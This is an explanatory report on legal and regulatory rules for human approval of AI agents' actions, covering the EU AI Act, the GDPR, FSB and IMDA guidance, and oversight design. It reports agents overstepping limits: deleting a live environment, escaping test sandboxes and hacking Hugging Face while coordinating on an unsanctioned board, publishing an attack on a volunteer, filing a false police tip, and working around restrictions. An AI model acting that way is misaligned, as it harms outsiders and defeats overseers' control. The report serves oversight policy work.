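# Rules on Human Review of AI Agents and on Acts Agents May Not Perform

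## What AI agents do and what an oversight rule must specify

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems, for example by sending an email, changing a customer record or paying a bill. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Experts have not settled on one definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features instead: agents plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that they do this with only limited human oversight.

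That addition creates the regulatory problem. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but when an agent pays the wrong supplier, the money has already been sent. Oversight rules therefore specify which actions a person must review and which an agent may not perform at all. Some of these rules are law, some are advice from regulators, and many are limits that companies have set for themselves.

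### From a goal to an effect

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a retailer has handed its routine purchasing to an agent. The agent makes 2,000 payments a day, most of them small.

A person gives the agent a goal, such as keeping the shelves stocked within a monthly budget. The language model turns the goal into a plan: check stock levels, compare suppliers' prices, place an order, pay the invoice. The model can only produce text, so to carry out a step it calls a tool, a piece of software that connects the agent to another system such as a stock database or a bank. The call is a short structured message that contains the tool's name and the details it needs, which for a payment are the supplier's account number and an amount. The tool runs, the bank moves the money, and the model receives a confirmation and picks the next step. Each such operation on an outside system is called an action.

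Errors can enter at any stage, and a person who reviews only one stage may miss errors in the others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single call. For example, a manager at the retailer who approves "pay this week's invoices" has not seen that two digits of an account number are swapped.

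IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. One agent may be able to read a database but not change it, while another may work only in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which it should not be able to affect other systems. A computer-use agent, whose main tool is a whole computer with a browser, can click and type almost anything a person could. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. Requiring human review lowers the agent's autonomy without changing its action-space, whereas removing a tool shrinks the action-space.

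Companies have tried small versions of the purchasing agent. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but the cubes are instructive because each sale lost only a little, so a rule that applied only to large amounts would have let every sale through.

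### Incidents that drew regulators' attention

In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, stopped working for about 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. It reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live set-up it was working in. According to GeekWire, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

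Amazon rejects this reading. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands by hand, could have caused the same fault. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region of mainland China. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes it as a regional outage, which suggests a wider interruption.

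The newspaper reported that an agent chose a destructive step that nobody had to approve, while Amazon said somebody had set the permissions wrongly. This dispute over blame matters less for an oversight rule than it might seem, because neither account mentions a person who had to approve the change before it went through. Amazon has since added one by requiring peer review for access to production, its live systems.

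Two months later, an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, offered a contribution to a software project. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that after a volunteer turned it down, the agent wrote and published an article attacking that volunteer. This is harder to undo than deleting an environment, which engineers can rebuild, because nobody can make readers forget the article.

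In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. It did so in pursuit of a goal that it took far beyond what the researchers intended, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

Financial regulators also responded to these incidents. On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published final guidance on AI for banks and other firms. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB changed its June draft, and firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

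### Before, during or after the action

An oversight rule needs more than triggers. A complete rule specifies which actions it covers, when a person reviews them, how many of them the person reviews, who that person is, what happens if nobody responds, and whom the rule binds. It is best to start with timing, because it determines what the reviewer can still change.

Under prior approval, a person must approve an action before it runs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes as the reviewer directed. The pause may occur because the deployer (the organisation using the agent) listed the action in advance as always needing approval, because the agent is uncertain and asks for help, or because the software coordinating the agents detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Only listing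 an action in advance guarantees review, since an agent that is confident but wrong has no reason to ask for help.

In live monitoring, a person watches the agent run and can stop it. The agent never waits for approval, so monitoring slows it little, but the person has only as long as the action takes to intervene. Gardhouse and Oueslati doubt that this is enough for agents that act at superhuman speed. They criticise the "stop button" in the EU's AI Act because an agent that places orders and executes transactions may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. If a manager halts the purchasing agent at noon, the morning's payments have still gone out, and some orders may be half-finished.

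In a later audit, a person reviews actions the agent has already taken, usually by reading its logs. The audit comes too late to prevent the errors it finds, but the deployer can still undo reversible actions, correct the agent's instructions or withdraw a permission before the next error.

Whether review comes before or after an act depends on which event one measures from. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or continues. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) favours a related design, in which agents produce drafts, dry runs and staged changes wherever the task permits. If the purchasing agent collects the day's payments in a file and the bank sends nothing until evening, a person who reads the file at five o'clock reviews it after the agent's work but before the money moves.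 For preventing harm, that is prior approval. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control". A rule that requires review "before completion" could permit either unless it specifies what is being completed.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, raises a more general doubt. It argues that continuous intervention on single actions destroys the autonomy for which people deploy agents, while intervention on patterns across many actions is too coarse to prevent a harm whose pattern becomes clear only afterwards. Both points seem right, but they count most strongly against a rule that sets the same moment of review for every action. A deployer can require prior approval for a few grave actions, monitor some others live and audit the rest.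 The argument does help explain the growing interest in limits set on an agent before it starts work.

### Coverage, volume, reviewers and silence

Few rules require human approval for every action. Most name a trigger, a condition that makes approval compulsory, such as an irreversible effect. A numerical trigger, such as a payment above a set sum, is called a threshold. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* says that deployers should explicitly assign an oversight regime to each of these types of action: financial transfers, deletions, the handling of passwords and other credentials, permission changes, and messages to outsiders. The regimes can differ, but without an explicit assignment, the software's defaults determine how a whole class of actions is treated.

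The choice of triggers largely determines how many actions a person sees. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement:

- The agent proposes and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. The person can also step in at any time.
- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a predefined amount.
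- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

If every payment needs approval, someone at the retailer receives 2,000 requests a day, whereas a threshold would leave only the larger payments to review. For audits, the volume of review is set by the sampling rate, the share of actions that a person checks. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and *Agent-Native Applications* adds that overly frequent requests can lower the quality of reviews.

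The reviewer is the person who approves, refuses or checks an agent's actions. This is often whoever gave the agent its task. Providers, the companies that build and supply agents, design them to ask their users for approval as they work, which blurs the distinction between user and overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes. A buyer who wants an order to go through today has an interest in approving it. Amazon's peer review brings in a colleague, which takes a second person's time. Whoever the reviewer is, the role means little without the power to intervene. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* states that the reviewer must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state.

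A rule must also specify what happens when a request goes unanswered because the reviewer is asleep, on leave or in a meeting. It can treat silence as refusal, treat it as consent after some delay, or pass the request to someone else. IMDA suggests refusal by default when human supervisors are unreachable, and also when an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy. Refusal looks safer for payments, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. But a supplier may hold back a delivery if payment is late, and a deployer with too few reviewers will be tempted to loosen the triggers for review. Consent by silence avoids the delay, but it reduces prior approval to a chance to object, which gives no protection when the reviewer is away.

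### Whom the rule binds

Two rules with the same wording can differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding law and requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, although lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. IMDA's framework is guidance. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, presents it as help for organisations that want to deploy agents responsibly. The Financial Stability Board's work is not binding either. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), opens with a notice that the board's decisions create no legal rights or obligations. Amazon's peer review is a limit the company set for itself.

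A rule must also say who has to comply with it. A provider can build an approval step into the product, but only the deployer can decide who reviews the requests and how much time that person has. If the duty falls only on the provider, a retailer that deploys the agent could have a well-designed approval screen and nobody assigned to look at it.

### Review requirements and bans

A review requirement lets an agent perform an act if a person approves it, while a ban forbids the act even if a person would approve it. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, has settings for both. In a case study that IMDA published, Tencent explains that "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules govern the agent's use of external tools. Under "allow" the call runs, under "ask" it waits for a person, and under "deny" it does not run and no reviewer can approve it.

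An agent's action fails under both refusal by default and a ban, but an action that stalls because the reviewer is away can run once the reviewer returns. Restrictions also differ in who can lift them. A company can rewrite its own "deny" rule at any time, but a deployer cannot lift a prohibition in law. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act contains both outright prohibitions and requirements that permitted systems must meet.

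A ban is shorter to write than a review requirement because it doesn't have to specify a reviewer, a sampling rate or what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. Most of the difficulty is in defining the forbidden act. For instance, a retailer that forbids its agent to pay new suppliers has to decide whether an existing supplier with a new bank account counts as new.

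## What current law requires and who answers for breaches

When the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act takes effect, it will apply only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include the retailer's purchasing agent. Data protection law already gives people rights against some automated decisions, but it also doesn't specify which of an agent's actions a person must approve.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

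Article 14 of the Act applies to providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions
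- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do these things, but it does not set how often anyone must do them or list actions that must wait for approval. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider that sells an agent for screening job applications, with a readable log, a good manual and a stop button, may well have met Article 14 even if the employer's overseer opens the log once a month. The closest thing to an approval requirement is a rule for remote biometric identification, under which two people must generally confirm a match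 before the deployer acts on it.

The employer, as deployer, decides how often the overseer opens the log, because Article 26, too, sets no sampling rate. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and other financial firms subject to governance rules under financial services law satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

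Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles. A provider can leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but they conclude that the deployer has no clear obligation to carry them out. They read the deployer's monitoring duty as a passive one, to watch the system and suspend it when a risk appears.

This may be too pessimistic. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", so deployers seem to be expected to implement those measures. If the instructions for a recruitment agent require a person to approve every rejection, an employer who switches off the approval step is not following them. Review frequencies and lists of restricted actions could then become legally binding through the provider's instructions. But providers write these instructions, and a provider that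 requires a lot of staff time for oversight may lose customers to one that requires less.

An agent's provider may also not know enough to write good instructions. To explain the agent's limits to an overseer, the provider needs to understand the language model inside it, which often comes from another company. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act requires too little disclosure from model providers to make this possible. They also note that a kill-switch, which shuts a system down when certain events occur, works only if somebody has predicted those events. Predicting them is hard when people deploy an agent because it can handle unfamiliar situations.

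Technical standards could settle some of this, and Gardhouse and Oueslati want the European standards bodies to specify how a company can meet the oversight duty for an autonomous agent. The duties have been delayed because those standards are late.

### Which agents count as high-risk, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The European Commission gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products such as lifts or toys.

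A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws regulate. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III to the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. The Act does not define "agent", so being one does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains what this means for common kinds of agent. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk. One that answers customers and processes refunds is high-risk only if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment is high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness.

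The invoice agent resembles the retailer's purchasing agent, which could empty the company's bank account without coming under Articles 14 and 26. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the loss of the retailer's money is not one of these risks. The EU's main oversight rule therefore does not cover many of the payments, deletions and messages for which companies now use agents.

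General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same computer-use agent can order paper and rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines of May 2026 in which the Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk by default. To avoid this, the provider must explicitly limit the intended purpose and exclude high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer does not help if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the guidelines are adopted in this form, providers will have a strong reason to exclude recruitment and credit decisions in writing.

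A company that changes the intended purpose of such an agent, making it high-risk, legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The new provider could therefore be responsible for meeting Article 14's design duty for software it did not write and cannot fully inspect.

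Providers mostly classify their own systems, and no regulator has to approve the result before sale. Even careful providers seem likely to make mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts reviewed 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. That study predates the final text of the Act, but similar doubts remain for agents. For instance, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as part of a vocational training institution.

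Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts after release in ways that nobody can trace. An agent may drift because it accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback, for example. The Act permits changes that the provider anticipated but treats a "substantial modification" differently, and a provider who cannot trace the drift cannot tell when the agent has undergone one.

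The conclusion depends on the word "untraceable", so a provider that logs every action and limits what the agent can remember might escape it. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A company needs much the same inventory before it can decide which actions a person should approve.

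### Rights against automated decisions

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to agents that handle personal data, whatever their risk class. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

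Whether Article 22 applies depends on the effect on a person, so it can cover a tool call in one case and not in another. It is irrelevant when a recruitment agent sends an email to confirm an interview, but it probably applies when the agent sends one to tell a candidate that it has rejected them. It would rarely cover the retailer's payments to supplier companies.

Unlike prior approval, human review under an Article 22 exception happens only after the decision, and only if the affected individual asks for it. Someone who doesn't know that an agent made the decision is unlikely to ask.

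Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if human review is a token gesture, such as an employee clicking "approve" on everything. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, an agent's shortlist might count as the decision if the recruiter always follows it.

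The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so having someone approve it without considering it is not enough. The UK rules are otherwise looser, restricting significant automated decisions mainly when they use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, the organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Parliament did not set a minimum time for review or specify what information a reviewer must have, so an employer has to judge for itself whether thirty seconds per candidate is meaningful.

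### The United States

American regulators mostly apply general duties to AI agents. In its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, lists risks that include agents acting without human validation and approval and agents exceeding the authority their users intended. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict their behaviour. The report is guidance and creates no new requirements, but FINRA's existing supervision rules still bind brokers when they give work to software.

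Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill specifically about agents, on 21 July 2026. It is a proposal and has no legal force. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending before that committee and calls it one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate agents that consumers use.

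The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, would let users of online platforms with more than 50 million US customers appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change account settings for them. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which would remove providers that broke the rules. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. It or a certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each registration, so an agent might operate for months before anyone evaluated it.

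Once registered, the agent would owe its user duties much like those of a trustee or other fiduciary. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can request. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

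This list includes no approval triggers. An agent could buy a $3,000 sofa without asking if the purchase fitted the user's reasonable expectations, and whether it should have asked would become clear only in a later dispute. The FTC could narrow this gap, because the draft would let it set special terms for particular commercial settings, including the scope of an agent's access.

The draft also bars providers from limiting these duties by contract or "any form of user consent". A provider could not treat a click on "approve" as a general release from liability, although the click would still be evidence that the user wanted the purchase.

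### How a breach comes to light

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that authorities under the AI Act learn of problems from companies' own reports, from outsiders such as whistleblowers and complaining citizens, and from their own investigations. The authorities can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, read source code. They can also order a company to withdraw a system from the market.

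Self-reporting is the weakest part of the law for agents. Providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system, but an agent's mistake may come from the model, a tool, the deployer's settings or some combination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the AI evaluation organisation METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack. Even with complete logs, establishing which agent's action caused which part of the damage would take a long time.

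Even a simple incident can go unreported for months, as a case in Philadelphia shows. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website. The tip was eventually marked as spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune and The Business Times covered the Philadelphia case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

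The reporting duty in Article 26 probably would not have shortened that delay, even if it had applied. A deployer must report a serious incident "immediately", but only once it has identified one, and a false tip in a spam folder may not be serious enough to count. To detect incidents sooner, someone has to read the logs on a schedule, which Article 26 does not require. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limits what the models can do and so does not need a reviewer.

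For now, enforcement of the AI Act focuses on the companies that make the models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to a 4 December Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

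According to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, while some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. These investigations cannot enforce Articles 14 and 26, which do not yet apply. Once those articles apply, most large companies that breach them will face the same maximum fine. Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR already carry a higher maximum of €20 million or 4% of turnover.

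Large fines deter little if few people are available to investigate. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties, but the Commission's AI Office takes over where one company makes both the model and the system. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office had 125 staff in late 2025, across all its tasks. METR employs 30 people and evaluates little besides the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Private lawsuits cannot easily make up for a shortage of officials, because the Act gives individuals no right to sue under it and they have to find another law that the same conduct breaks.

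### The overseer as liability sponge

A fine punishes a breach but does not return money an agent has lost. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Warner's bill would not settle whether the consumer, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider bears the cost.

European law leaves gaps too. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a retailer whose AI agent paid the wrong supplier would have to rely on its contracts.

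In practice, people tend to blame whoever is closest to an automated system when it fails. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who has little control over such a system but absorbs the blame for its failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Critics of human oversight rules similarly warn that a named overseer becomes a "liability sponge".

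Suppose the retailer assigns one employee to approve all 2,000 of the agent's daily payments. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves about 14 seconds for each. When a fraudulent invoice gets through, the record lists the employee as the approver. The employee didn't choose the agent or the number of payments, but the company can cite the approval as proof that a human was in control.

The AI Act offers reviewers some protection. Its fines for breaches of Articles 14 and 26 fall on providers and deployers, so an employee who reviews an agent's work for a company would not have to pay them. Article 26 also requires the company to give its overseers authority and support, and 14 seconds per payment hardly counts as support. But the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining the reviewer, and it will not cover the retailer's payments in any case.

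One proposal is to hold liable whoever decided to delegate a task to an agent. For example, whoever decided that an agent should make payments, at a given volume and with given permissions, would answer for the result whether or not somebody clicked "approve". This places liability on people who can change the permissions, the thresholds and the number of reviewers. It also removes the incentive for token review, because an approval step would no longer provide legal cover and would be worth paying for only if it caught errors. Some companies might respond by cutting reviewers altogether, but they would then bear the full loss from every error those reviewers would have caught, which gives them a reason to keep the effective ones.

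Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties delegate at once. The model's maker, the agent's provider and the deployer each make choices that the others cannot see. In the dispute over Amazon's Kiro, the decision at fault differs depending on whether the agent or its access permissions were to blame. The AI Act's rule on changed purposes partly addresses this problem, since a company that turns an agent to a high-risk use takes on the duties that go with that use. Warner's draft attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the agent's provider, but leaves unresolved who answers for a single serious mistake.

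The principle fits consumers least well. Someone who asks an agent to book a good hotel has also decided to delegate, so a strict version of the principle would make that person pay for the room. It makes more sense for a company, which can set spending limits and hire reviewers, than for a traveller who gave a one-sentence instruction.

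## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

The law rarely specifies which actions need a person's approval, so companies mostly decide for themselves. The most detailed official advice comes from finance, where firms have long limited how much one employee may pay out alone.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board gave banks, insurers and other financial firms 12 practices to choose from, one of which concerns human oversight. It suggested that firms define which actions agents may not take and which need a person's approval at a checkpoint. The checkpoints would cover high-risk actions and any step outside the scope a person originally gave the agent.

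The FSB was more specific about agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm could require a person's approval, or dual authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. It could also deny the agent access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute every payment the agent prepares. At the retailer, people might approve ten payments a day under the first control, but they would have to execute all 2,000 under the second.

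The FSB let each firm set the value, and the industry wanted that kind of freedom. The FSB (2026) lists bank associations from the United States, Germany and Spain among the respondents. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, asked the board to keep its text principles-based and technology-neutral, and not to let the practices and case studies become prescriptive. JPMorganChase said it was strongly aligned with the board's approach. Some individuals wanted more detail. Stephen T, for example, proposed five additions to "convert an aspiration into an examinable control".

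GFMA had reason to worry about examples. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says the practices create no new international standard but will probably influence supervisors anyway. If the FSB had printed $10,000 as a sample threshold, bank examiners might soon have asked every bank with a higher threshold to justify it. But without a sample number, a small firm has no starting point for setting its own.

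The final text of 15 October is firmer about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB cited feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks of agents. The FSB asks for risk-based triggers and now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. Press accounts describe the triggers only in general terms, so the value threshold and dual authorisation are best cited as examples from the draft.

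Like the draft, the final practices are voluntary. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks.

The FSB's decision to drop the phrase "synthetic employees" is also relevant to choosing what should trigger human approval. The draft had suggested adapting human resources controls to agents. Spending limits are one such control, but a limit that works for an employee can be far too loose for an agent. A junior buyer who may sign for up to $5,000 makes a few purchases a day and would probably ask a colleague about an odd one. An agent with the same limit could make hundreds of $4,900 payments in a morning. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the draft's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed".

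Many financial firms have not yet had to choose which agent actions need a person's approval. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Approval triggers start to matter when a firm lets agents act without a person making or executing the decision.

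### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA's guidance of January 2026 applies to every sector. It advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, and it describes four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could make the organisation liable
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment
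- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above an amount they choose

The list counts payments of any size as irreversible. Taken literally, it would require a person to approve all 2,000 of the retailer's payments, including the one for printer paper. IMDA probably doesn't intend this, because its looser degrees of human involvement let a deployer require approval only above a predefined amount. The list works better as a set of candidates that a deployer can choose from and combine.

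### Irreversible actions

Irreversibility is the most natural criterion for requiring a person's approval, because a later audit cannot undo the action. This criterion covers permanent deletions and published articles, which a money threshold would allow without approval.

A rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions misses actions that somebody could undo but doesn't undo in time. Whether an action can be fully reversed depends on how quickly the deployer notices it. If a retailer's agent sets a wrong price at nine in the morning, a manager can correct it later with one click, but the day's customers have already paid the wrong price. Similarly, a manager can withdraw an outsider's access to a folder but can't retrieve copies the outsider has already made.

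The category of irreversible actions is also wider than it looks. An email can't be undone once someone has read it. A bank transfer is hard to recall, but an honest supplier will usually send the money back. A workable rule has to set limits on the time and cost of reversal, for example by requiring approval for any action that staff could not undo within a day for less than $100.

Deployers should test claims that an action is reversible before relying on them. Stephen T cites the draft's statement that overriding or remediating an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible", and asks the FSB to require tested deactivation for material or high-risk agents. Testing also makes sense for single actions. For example, a company that calls deletion reversible because it keeps backups should have recently restored data from one.

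Engineers can also reduce the number of actions that need approval in advance by changing the tools. For example, "delete" can move a file to a bin that empties after 30 days, and "send" can hold each email for ten minutes. These delays only help if somebody checks the deleted files and held emails before time runs out.

### Types of consequence

Another approach is to sort actions by whether they spend money, send a message, delete something or read private data. Software can often determine this from the tool's name, without estimating how likely harm is.

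In guidance published in November 2026, the FCA distinguished agents that only provide information from those that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* that the second group is the regulator's main concern. The guidance tells firms to identify which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. That authorisation licenses the firm and doesn't replace a person's approval of a single payment, but the same distinction could also be used to decide which actions need a person's approval.

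Sorting actions by type catches harmful actions that involve no payment. DIGIT recounts a case study from the final FSB report in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A payment threshold would not have stopped either attempt, but a rule requiring approval for every deletion would have stopped the second.

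The weakness of requiring approval by action type is that one type can include both trivial and disastrous acts. Deleting a duplicate draft and deleting the customer database are both deletions, and a reviewer who sees forty draft deletions may not look closely at the database deletion. Type-based rules also work poorly for general-purpose tools. A computer-use agent acts only through clicks and keystrokes, so these rules can't separate a click that orders a stapler from one that closes an account. They work best when each tool does one narrow thing.

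Reading private data is the hardest type of action to handle. It changes nothing, and an agent that answers customers has to do it all day, but it also gives the agent information it could leak. The Financial Stability Board suggested in its draft that firms watch for agents that query databases they don't need for the task, or open customer records more broadly than required. A deployer could require approval when an agent tries to read more than its task needs. For example, an agent answering a customer could open that customer's record without approval, but would have to stop and ask before opening 500 records.

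Devin, another individual who responded to the FSB, would sort actions by the kind of decision instead. Decisions on credit, insurance claims or market trades would require more evidence than routine administrative help. The proposal concerns records rather than approval, but it would separate an email that confirms receipt of a claim from one that rejects it, even though the two look the same to software. A person or another program would have to read the email to tell which it is.

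### Effects on outsiders

People outside the company never agreed to deal with its agent. They can't read its logs or switch it off, and the deployer often can't repair the harm done to them. A rule requiring approval for actions that affect outsiders would cover both the OpenClaw agent's article about a volunteer and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, neither of which involved a payment.

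A simple rule is to require approval for any message to an address outside the company. This is easy to check, but it doesn't cover files placed in a shared folder that a supplier can open. It also doesn't cover harm inside the company, such as the loss of its own sales records.

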